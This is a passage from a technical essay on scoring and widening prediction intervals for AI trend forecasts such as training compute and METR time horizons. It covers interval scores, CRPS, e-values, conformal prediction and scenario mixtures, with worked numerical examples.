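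Suppose past yearly changes average 25, the intervals for the next two years are 190–250 and 180–265, and the outcomes are 230 and 270. The interval score is 60 for the first year and 85 + 40 × 5 = 285 for the second, because the second outcome is 5 above its interval. The average score is 172.5, and dividing by 25 gives an MSIS of 6.9. Like MASE, the MSIS works poorly on raw data that grow fivefold each year, so a test on AI compute should use logarithms.

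A simple method can achieve a good MSIS. FFORMA's prediction intervals in M4 were a simple average of the intervals from three standard methods, and Wang and colleagues report that FFORMA's intervals placed second.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The interval score uses only the two ends of an interval. The CRPS uses the full forecast distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

The term 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome *y* is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *x*, the formula takes the forecast probability of an outcome at or below *x*, subtracts this term, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squared differences over all thresholds. Each squared difference is a Brier score, the standard penalty for a yes-or-no forecast.

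For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error. If the outcome is one unit above the center of the forecast, a point forecast scores 1.00, and normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 score 0.73, 0.60 and 0.66. The distribution whose standard deviation equals the error scores better than the narrower and wider ones.

The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so a tester can approximate it from a model that outputs only some quantiles. With TimesFM-3's nine quantiles, the approximation contains little information about the top and bottom tenths of the distribution. A planner worried mainly about unusually fast progress should give more weight to misses above a 90% or 95% interval than to the CRPS.

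### Pooling errors across series and horizons

A single AI series has too few outcomes for these checks, so the tester may want to combine several series. This requires putting their errors on a common scale. Lafond and colleagues point out that a tester can't tell whether a forecast error is large or small without knowing how large an error to expect. An error of 0.5 powers of ten would be large for a compute forecast one year ahead but ordinary for one five years ahead.

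The solution is to divide each error by its predicted spread, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. The table shows this calculation for three made-up errors. The predicted spreads for compute come from the random-walk formula with six past steps, and the spread for the time horizon is illustrative.

| Forecast | Error | Predicted spread | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log10 compute, one year ahead | +0.30 | 0.38 | +0.79 |
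| Log10 compute, three years ahead | +1.20 | 0.74 | +1.62 |
| Time horizon in doublings, one year ahead | +0.90 | 0.60 | +1.50 |

With six past steps, the random-walk formula's 90% interval for a scaled error is −2.015 to 2.015, so none of these outcomes is a miss. But all three errors are positive, which could be an early sign of bias. When the series have different numbers of past steps, the tester can convert each scaled error to a PIT using the *t* distribution for its series, then pool the PITs instead of the scaled errors.

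Related AI series add little independent evidence here too. If ten series always moved together, correct 90% intervals could contain all ten outcomes in 90% of years and none in the rest.

The PITs of overlapping forecasts of one series can also be correlated. Gneiting and colleagues note that this can happen even with ideal forecasts, for PITs up to *k* − 1 steps apart when the forecasts are made *k* steps ahead. For one-year forecasts made every quarter, the limit is three quarters apart. A correlation between PITs a year or more apart suggests that the forecaster did not learn from earlier errors.

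Someone testing AI forecasts can account for this dependence by simulating the whole test, as Farmer and Lafond did. But the simulation must also include shocks that affect several series at once, or the pooled result will look more certain than it is.

### Checking as outcomes arrive

A tester may want to update the results every time a forecast resolves. But *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) explains that ordinary significance tests are valid only if the tester fixes the evaluation period in advance. Someone who repeats such a test every quarter and stops at the first significant result will reject correct intervals too often.

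Arnold and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value measures evidence against calibration, and its average is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It works like the winnings from a fair bet that the forecasts are not calibrated. An e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level, no matter when the tester chooses to stop the test.

For example, a tester who suspects that 90% intervals really have 70% coverage can start with an e-value of 1, multiply it by 3 (0.3/0.1) after each miss, and multiply it by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9) after each hit. If the true coverage is 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. Three misses in ten forecasts give an e-value of 4.6, and four give 17.9, so the tester needs five to pass 20. This standard is stricter than the three misses in the earlier table because it allows the tester to check at any time. Arnold and colleagues apply the same principle to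 the full set of PITs.

Forecasts for several steps ahead are harder to monitor because they overlap. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) combines e-values differently for such forecasts and treats only the one-step test as valid at any stopping time. Someone testing AI forecasts could avoid the overlap by using one-year forecasts made in the same month each year, so that each resolves before the next begins, but this would give only one result a year.

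### One date or the whole path

When each of the next five years has its own 90% interval, the chance that all five outcomes fall inside their intervals can be well below 90%. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) explains that if the misses were independent, the chance for *H* periods would be (1 − α)^*H*, where 1 − α is the coverage of each interval. For five 90% intervals, that is 59%.

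Misses on a growing AI series are unlikely to be independent, because a lasting shock in one year can also cause misses in later years. For a random walk with normal shocks and correct intervals, the chance that the whole path stays inside the intervals is therefore between 59% and 90%.

Real data also show that misses occur together. In a comparison on the 3,003 series from the M3 competition, a few series had every outcome fall outside its interval. With six independent 95% intervals, the chance of all six missing would be about one in 64 million.

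The simplest way to cover a whole path is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of periods. A 90% band for five years then consists of five 98% intervals. In the compute example with six past steps, this makes each interval 67% wider. The resulting band is safe but often wider than necessary, because the correction doesn't account for misses that tend to coincide.

A method that simulates future paths, such as DeepAR, can produce a narrower band. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) describes the following steps:

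1. Calculate the center and spread of the simulated values for each future date.
2. For each simulated path, find its largest distance from the center on any date, measured in units of that date's spread.
3. Choose the distance that 90% of paths do not exceed.
4. Extend the band by that many spreads on either side of the center on every date.

The band contains 90% of the simulated paths, but it will contain 90% of real ones only if the model is right. *Foundation Model Forecasts* therefore recommends checking the band's coverage on held-out data. Each real path counts as one hit or one miss, however many dates it contains, so AI data provide very few chances to check a five-year band.

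Separate quantiles for each date, like those from TimesFM-3, don't show how values on different dates move together. They are enough to estimate how large training compute might be in 2029, but a planner who needs to know whether it will stay below a limit every year until then needs a band for the whole path. For a record that can only rise, the final year's quantiles are enough, because a record below the limit in that year was also below it in every earlier year.

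### Checking dates that have not arrived

Many AI forecasts give an interval for the date when a series will cross a threshold. In the compute example, the 90% interval for 1,000-fold growth runs from about 2.4 to 9.1 years after the forecast. The interval misses if the series crosses the threshold before 2.4 years or has not crossed it by 9.1 years. If the series has not crossed it after five years, it is too early to tell whether the interval missed.

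Counting only the thresholds that the series has already crossed makes correct intervals look bad. Suppose a tester checks many independent forecasts like this one after three years. If the forecasts are correct, 5% of the thresholds were crossed before the interval began at 2.4 years, and another 9% between 2.4 and 3 years. That makes 5 of every 14 resolved intervals misses, or 36%, although the true miss rate is 10%. All of these misses are early, because late ones can't appear until after 9.1 years, so the tester might wrongly conclude that the forecasts predicted crossings too late.

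A better check turns each date forecast into yes-or-no forecasts. Since a frontier record cannot fall, the series has crossed the threshold by a given date exactly when the record on that date is at or above it. In the compute example, the forecast gives a 14% chance of crossing within three years and a 67% chance within five. The Brier score is

(forecast probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the series has crossed and 0 if it has not.

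| Time since the forecast | Forecast chance of crossing | Score if crossed | Score if not crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 5 years | 67% | 0.11 | 0.45 |

With this method, an uncrossed threshold counts as evidence instead of dropping out of the sample. The tester should choose the check dates in advance and include every threshold for which a forecast exists. Scores for the same threshold at three and five years are not independent tests. The CRPS for the value on a given date adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds, so scoring many thresholds on that date approximates it.

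An early check can sometimes show that a prediction interval was wrong but not that it was right. The log-linear fit to METR's data gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a time horizon of 125 years. A crossing before June 2031 would fall outside this interval, but the absence of one would not confirm it, because the crossing could still come after October 2033. Forecasts from the same fit for lower thresholds would test the method sooner.

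The same approach works for forecasts that one series will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond calculate the probability that solar modules will be cheaper than a competing technology by a given year, using the forecast distribution of the difference between the two log costs. A forecaster could similarly calculate the probability that open AI models will catch up with closed ones by a given year, then score it against whether they did.

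### How often stated intervals fall short

Intervals from standard forecasting methods are usually too narrow. The M3 comparison measured the coverage of intervals from automatically selected models and of a combined interval that ran from the lower of the two lower limits to the higher of the two upper limits.

| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
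| ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Widest range from both | 83% | 94% |

Exponential smoothing's 95% intervals therefore missed about 10% of outcomes, twice as many as they should have. The assumption of normal errors was not the main cause. Intervals simulated from each model's own past errors, instead of calculated with the standard formulas, had slightly lower coverage, at 88% for exponential smoothing and 86% for ARIMA.

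Other tests found larger gaps. Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow* cites his 2002 study, in which 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes. He lists four sources of uncertainty:

- random errors in future observations
- estimation of the model's parameters
- choice of the model
- possible changes in the process that generates the data

Most intervals include only the first. The random walk with drift is one of the few models with a simple formula that also includes the second. However, Hyndman notes that one function for this model in the R forecasting package includes uncertainty about the drift, while another leaves it out. In the compute example, leaving it out would make the five-year interval 26% narrower.

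*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a simulation that isolates the third source. The simulation generates series from a known ARIMA process and forecasts each one twice, once with the correct form of the model and once with a form chosen automatically from the data. The difference in coverage shows the effect of choosing the form from the data. Someone forecasting AI compute or benchmarks could run the same test on artificial series with straight and bending trends.

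Chatfield (1998) writes in *Prediction Intervals* that intervals can also be too narrow because methods often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to past data suggests. An interval based on the scatter around a fitted AI trend will be too narrow for the same reason.

The type of series also matters. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, tested the widest-range method on data from the M1, M3 and tourism competitions. The method's intervals are deliberately wide, but on nonseasonal series their coverage was still too low in all three collections, at both the 80% and 95% levels. The AI series are also nonseasonal, so the M3 averages, which include many monthly and quarterly series, may be too optimistic for them.

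Ellis also found that coverage was more accurate for data with more frequent observations. This could explain why intervals in the M3 comparison had better coverage on series with longer forecast periods, since the monthly series had 18 forecasts each and the yearly series had six. The better coverage is therefore not good evidence that intervals become more reliable further into the future.

### What to report

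A forecaster who publishes intervals for AI trends should report:

- **The forecast:** its date, horizon, data vintage and scale, and whether the interval is for one date or a whole path.
- **The uncertainty:** which of Hyndman's four sources the interval includes.
- **The counts:** outcomes inside, above and below the interval at each horizon, with the number of non-overlapping forecasts.
- **The PITs:** every value if there are only a few, or a plot for each series if there are many.
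- **The scores:** average width, average penalty for misses and total interval score, next to those of a random walk with drift on the same dates.
- **The crossing dates:** every threshold in the original forecast, including those that the series has not yet reached.

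## What can be done when intervals are too narrow?

A prediction interval is too narrow when the forecaster leaves out an important source of error. Five omissions are common in forecasts of AI trends.

| What the interval leaves out | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the slope | Include the error from estimating growth on a short record |
| Accumulated shocks | Use a random walk instead of scatter around a fixed line |
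| A change of trend | Give explicit probabilities to other growth rates |
| Measurement error | Add the uncertainty of the latest measurement and of the outcome |
| Choice of model | Mix forecasts from several models and fitting windows |

One fix is to include measurement error, which is easy to overlook. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.28 powers of ten. If yearly shocks to the true horizon have a standard deviation of 0.35 on the same scale, a one-year forecast that starts from this measurement has a standard deviation of √(0.35² + 0.28²), or 0.45. If METR measures the outcome just as imprecisely, the standard deviation rises to 0.53, so the interval should be about 50% wider than one that includes only the shocks. A forecaster who estimates the shocks from measured horizons has already counted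 some of this error and shouldn't add all of it again.

Conformal prediction needs no separate allowance for each source. It sets the interval's width from the method's own past forecast errors, whatever caused them.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe as a procedure that works with any forecasting method. For a one-year forecast of training compute, the steps are:

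1. Fit the method to the early part of the record.
2. Forecast later dates that the method has not seen, and record the size of each error. These are the calibration errors.
3. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest.
4. For an interval with coverage 1 − α, take the error at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
5. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends.

Suppose the nine calibration errors, in powers of ten, are 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.44 and 0.61, and the new forecast is growth of 0.70. For an 80% interval, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the interval uses the eighth error and is 0.70 ± 0.44. For a 90% interval, the position is 9, so the interval is 0.70 ± 0.61, or growth by a factor of 1.2 to 20. For a 95% interval, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, and the interval is infinite because there is no tenth error.

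The minimum sample follows from counting positions. If the next error is equally likely to take any place among all *n* + 1 errors, it exceeds every past error with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The largest past error therefore gives a coverage of *n*/(*n* + 1). This is at least 1 − α only if

*n* ≥ (1 − α)/α

A finite 90% interval needs at least 0.9/0.1 = 9 calibration errors, and a 95% interval needs at least 0.95/0.05 = 19. AI compute data since 2020 contain five non-overlapping one-year windows, which support an interval of at most 83%, and two non-overlapping two-year windows, which support at most 67%.

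Nine errors are enough for a finite interval but not for a reliable one. The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine errors the forecaster might have drawn. If all nine come from the smallest 80% of possible errors, which has a 13% chance (0.8⁹), the interval will contain less than 80% of future outcomes. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the full distribution of coverage. A forecaster needs 90 calibration errors for a 90% chance that a 90% interval's true coverage is between 85% and 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

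A pretrained forecaster can leave more data for calibration because it needs no training on the new series. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models gave more reliable conformal intervals than statistical methods and decision trees when data were scarce. Their shortest series had 66 monthly observations. Setting aside 20% of those provides about 13 for calibration, while a pretrained model that takes 32 months as input leaves up to 34. But a quarterly record of AI compute since 2020 has only 27 observations, so a 32-observation input would leave none for calibration.

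### Why a trend break violates the assumption

Split conformal prediction assumes that the errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the past errors and the next one is equally probable. The next error is therefore no more likely to be the largest than any of the past errors.

A growing series can still have exchangeable errors. If compute grows steadily and the forecaster measures errors on a log scale, errors from 2022 and 2026 may well have the same distribution. Stocker and colleagues consider changes in the distribution the main problem, and say that dependence between neighboring errors does limited damage if the process is otherwise stable.

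A trend break is such a change. Suppose a forecaster knows that compute has grown by 0.70 powers of ten per year, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.35, and growth then drops to 0.40. Forecasts that use the old rate will be too high by 0.30 after one year and 1.50 after five, on top of the usual shocks. Intervals calibrated before the break to contain 90% of outcomes will contain about 78% at one year and 39% at five. The largest errors come at the end of the list, so their order is informative.

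### Widening the interval after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the stated miss rate as outcomes arrive. If the target miss rate is α and the current setting is α(*t*), the next setting is

α(*t*+1) = α(*t*) + γ × (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.10 and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the setting from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is a 94.5% interval. Each hit raises the setting by 0.005, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss.

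In simulations by Stocker and colleagues, the average of a series jumped by one standard deviation just after calibration ended. Ordinary split conformal intervals then contained about 84% of outcomes instead of 90%, while adaptive intervals stayed near 90%. Two versions that gave recent errors more weight also stayed near 90%. This is hard to explain because all of those errors came from before the jump.

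Adaptive intervals can keep their coverage by becoming very wide. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, Krishna J. and Kumar, 2026) reports a simulation in which a regression model that was not refitted forecast about 4 units too low after a level shift. The adaptive 90% intervals had an average width of 8.67, although correctly centered intervals would have needed only 3.43. The paper's correction moves the center by an estimate of the average recent error, which reduced the width to 5.50 with the same coverage. On three real datasets without a known shift, however, the correction made interval scores 6% to 15% worse.

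The correction also didn't help a random walk, which adjusts to a level shift immediately. But after growth slows, a random walk's forecasts stay too high until its drift estimate includes enough new steps.

The adjustment is hard to use with short records. With a step size γ of 0.05, the first miss raises the stated coverage from 90% to 94.5%, which requires at least 18 calibration errors. A forecaster who started with nine, the minimum for a 90% interval, would then get an infinite interval. A common step size of 0.005 avoids this but adapts very slowly. Five misses in a row, which would take five years on yearly data, would raise the stated coverage only to 92.25%.

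### Several horizons

Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon, so each horizon needs its own list of calibration errors. An error also can't be measured until the forecast date, which is 2029 for a three-year forecast made in 2026. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, developed AcMCP for this problem. It adjusts the upper and lower ends of the interval separately after each outcome. It also predicts the next error at each horizon from past errors at that horizon and from the errors expected at shorter horizons.

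They guarantee that long-run coverage at each horizon will be at least the stated level, however the data change. The guarantee does not apply to any particular interval, and it is weak for short records. With *n* completed forecasts made *h* steps ahead, the delay alone allows a shortfall of 2*h*/*n*. For 20 quarterly forecasts of AI compute one year ahead, that is 2 × 4/20, or 40 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage of 90% intervals is at most 50%.

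The test most like an AI trend used monthly spending on eating out in the Australian state of Victoria, which rose from 1982 to 2019. Multi-step versions of split, weighted and adaptive conformal prediction all gave intervals that contained too few outcomes at eight or more months ahead. At 12 months, AcMCP's 90% intervals contained 91.6% of outcomes. An adaptive method's intervals contained 85.5%, even though Wang and Hyndman had chosen its step size using the test data. AcMCP's median interval was 64% wider than the adaptive method's. Across all their datasets, Wang and Hyndman had to cap at least one end of between 12% and 89% of the tuned adaptive method's intervals, in many cases because that end would have been infinite.

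These tests used much longer records than AI forecasters have.

| Test | Observations for training | Calibration errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stocker and colleagues, simulated jump | 300 | 300 |
| Lade and colleagues, simulated shifts | 500 | 50 to 200 |
| Wang and Hyndman, daily electricity demand | Two years | 100 |
| Wang and Hyndman, monthly spending | 240 | 60 |

Covering a whole path takes even more data. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) divides the squared error at each horizon by its recent average, so that the longest horizon doesn't dominate, and then averages the results into a single score for the path. But each path provides only one score, so a 90% region needs at least nine paths. Nine non-overlapping five-year paths would take 45 years of data, and the method assumes that the series is stationary throughout.

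### Borrowing error sizes from other technologies

A forecaster with too few past forecast errors for AI can use errors from other technologies, again after putting them on a common scale. One way to do this is to divide each technology's yearly shocks by its yearly improvement, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks.

The table does this for the five fastest-improving technologies in their data, using natural logarithms. The last column applies each ratio to compute growth of 0.70 powers of ten per year.

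| Technology | Yearly improvement | Standard deviation of shocks | Ratio | Implied shock for AI compute (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| DRAM memory | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The compute examples use an illustrative figure of 0.35, which is at the low end of this range. Using the figure for laser diodes, the middle of the five, would make the interval about 60% wider.

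The forecaster can also use the estimate from other technologies that 63% of one year's shock carries over to the next. This assumes that AI forecast errors resemble those of other technologies, instead of assuming that future AI errors will resemble past ones. The new assumption may be wrong, because compute depends on what a few companies decide to spend, while the data from other technologies are mostly costs and prices across whole industries.

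### Mixing models and fitting windows

If several models or fitting windows are plausible, the forecaster can give each a probability and combine their distributions into a mixture. This is different from averaging the ends of their intervals. If two intervals have the same width but different centers, averaging the ends gives another interval of that width, as if the models agreed. A mixture includes the disagreement:

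total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their central forecasts

For example, METR's three fitting windows gave forecasts of 70, 254 and 1,570 hours for the time horizon in November 2027. If each forecast is equally likely, the standard deviation between them is 0.55 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about 3.6, without counting shocks or measurement error.

Letting the date of a trend break vary has a similar effect. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, fitted separate lines before and after a break in a measure it calls the compute multiplier. With the break fixed at December 11, 2025, the 95% interval for the doubling time after the break was 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date again in each random resample of the data widened the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months. This raises the fastest yearly growth in the interval from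 about 37-fold to about 130-fold.

Both methods account only for trends and breaks that have already appeared in the data. Chen and Wang note that methods for finding breaks need enough information in each segment, and there is no data yet on a break that begins next year.

### Giving a probability to a change of slope

A forecaster can allow for future breaks in a trend by assigning probabilities to several growth rates. One reason to consider a slower rate for compute is that OpenAI's own spending projections imply its compute growth will slow from about 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the effect of this slowdown. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate falls in proportion to compute growth, and a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic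 progress, so it leaves out any speed-up from AI systems doing the research.

The following example uses three growth rates for frontier training compute. The slowest matches the recent growth in AI chip sales, and the fastest is slightly below an older estimate for 2012 to 2018. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
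| Slow | 2.5 times | 0.40 | 30% |
| Current | 5 times | 0.70 | 60% |
| Fast | 10 times | 1.00 | 10% |

Each rate starts immediately and lasts for the whole forecast. Errors around each central forecast follow the random-walk formula with six past steps and yearly shocks of 0.35. The lower end of the mixture's 90% interval is the value with 5% of the combined probability below it, which at five years is 0.61 powers of ten. The chance of less growth than that is about 12% in the slow scenario, 2% in the current one and 0.5% in the fast one, for a weighted average of 5%.

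| | Current rate only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval at one year (powers of ten) | −0.06 to 1.46 | −0.18 to 1.46 |
| 90% interval at five years (powers of ten) | 1.36 to 5.64 | 0.61 to 5.82 |
| Five-year interval as a growth factor | 23 to 430,000 | 4 to 660,000 |
| Chance of at least 1,000-fold growth in five years | 67% | 56% |

The one-year interval hardly changes. Since a record can't fall, a forecaster would cut both versions off at zero, which makes them identical. At five years the interval is about 22% wider, mostly at the lower end, because the slow scenario is three times as probable as the fast one. The borrowed 63% carry-over gives a similar five-year interval, from 0.75 to 6.25. A forecaster should be careful about combining the two remedies, because Farmer and Lafond chose the carry-over to match errors that already included some trend breaks.

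One objection is that the probabilities are judgements, since no dataset shows that a slowdown has a 30% chance. Lowering that probability to 10% and setting the current scenario's at 80% raises the interval's lower end at five years from 4-fold growth to 12-fold. Someone who wanted a particular interval could choose probabilities that produce it.

An interval from a single trend assumes a 100% probability that the current growth rate will continue. That judgement is hard to defend over five years, because the growth rates of AI chip sales and of the ECI have both changed markedly within the past few years. Writing down a probability for each possible growth rate lets other people disagree with a specific number, recalculate the interval, and score the forecast later.

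### Testing the repair

All of these repairs have settings, such as the step size, the borrowed shock size or the scenario probabilities, that a forecaster can adjust until past coverage looks right. The forecaster therefore has to test each repair on dates that weren't used to choose its settings. A forecast can be used for tuning only if its outcome was known before the test period began. For example, if the test starts in January 2024, a one-year forecast made in June 2023 has to be left out of tuning, because its outcome wasn't known until June 2024.

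The AI record has only five non-overlapping one-year windows. Splitting them leaves two or three for tuning and two or three for testing, which is too few for either. It is better to choose the settings on half of the past technologies, check them on the other half, and then apply them unchanged to AI data. The tester should compare interval scores as well as coverage.

Only later outcomes can provide a fair test of scenario probabilities chosen in December 2026.
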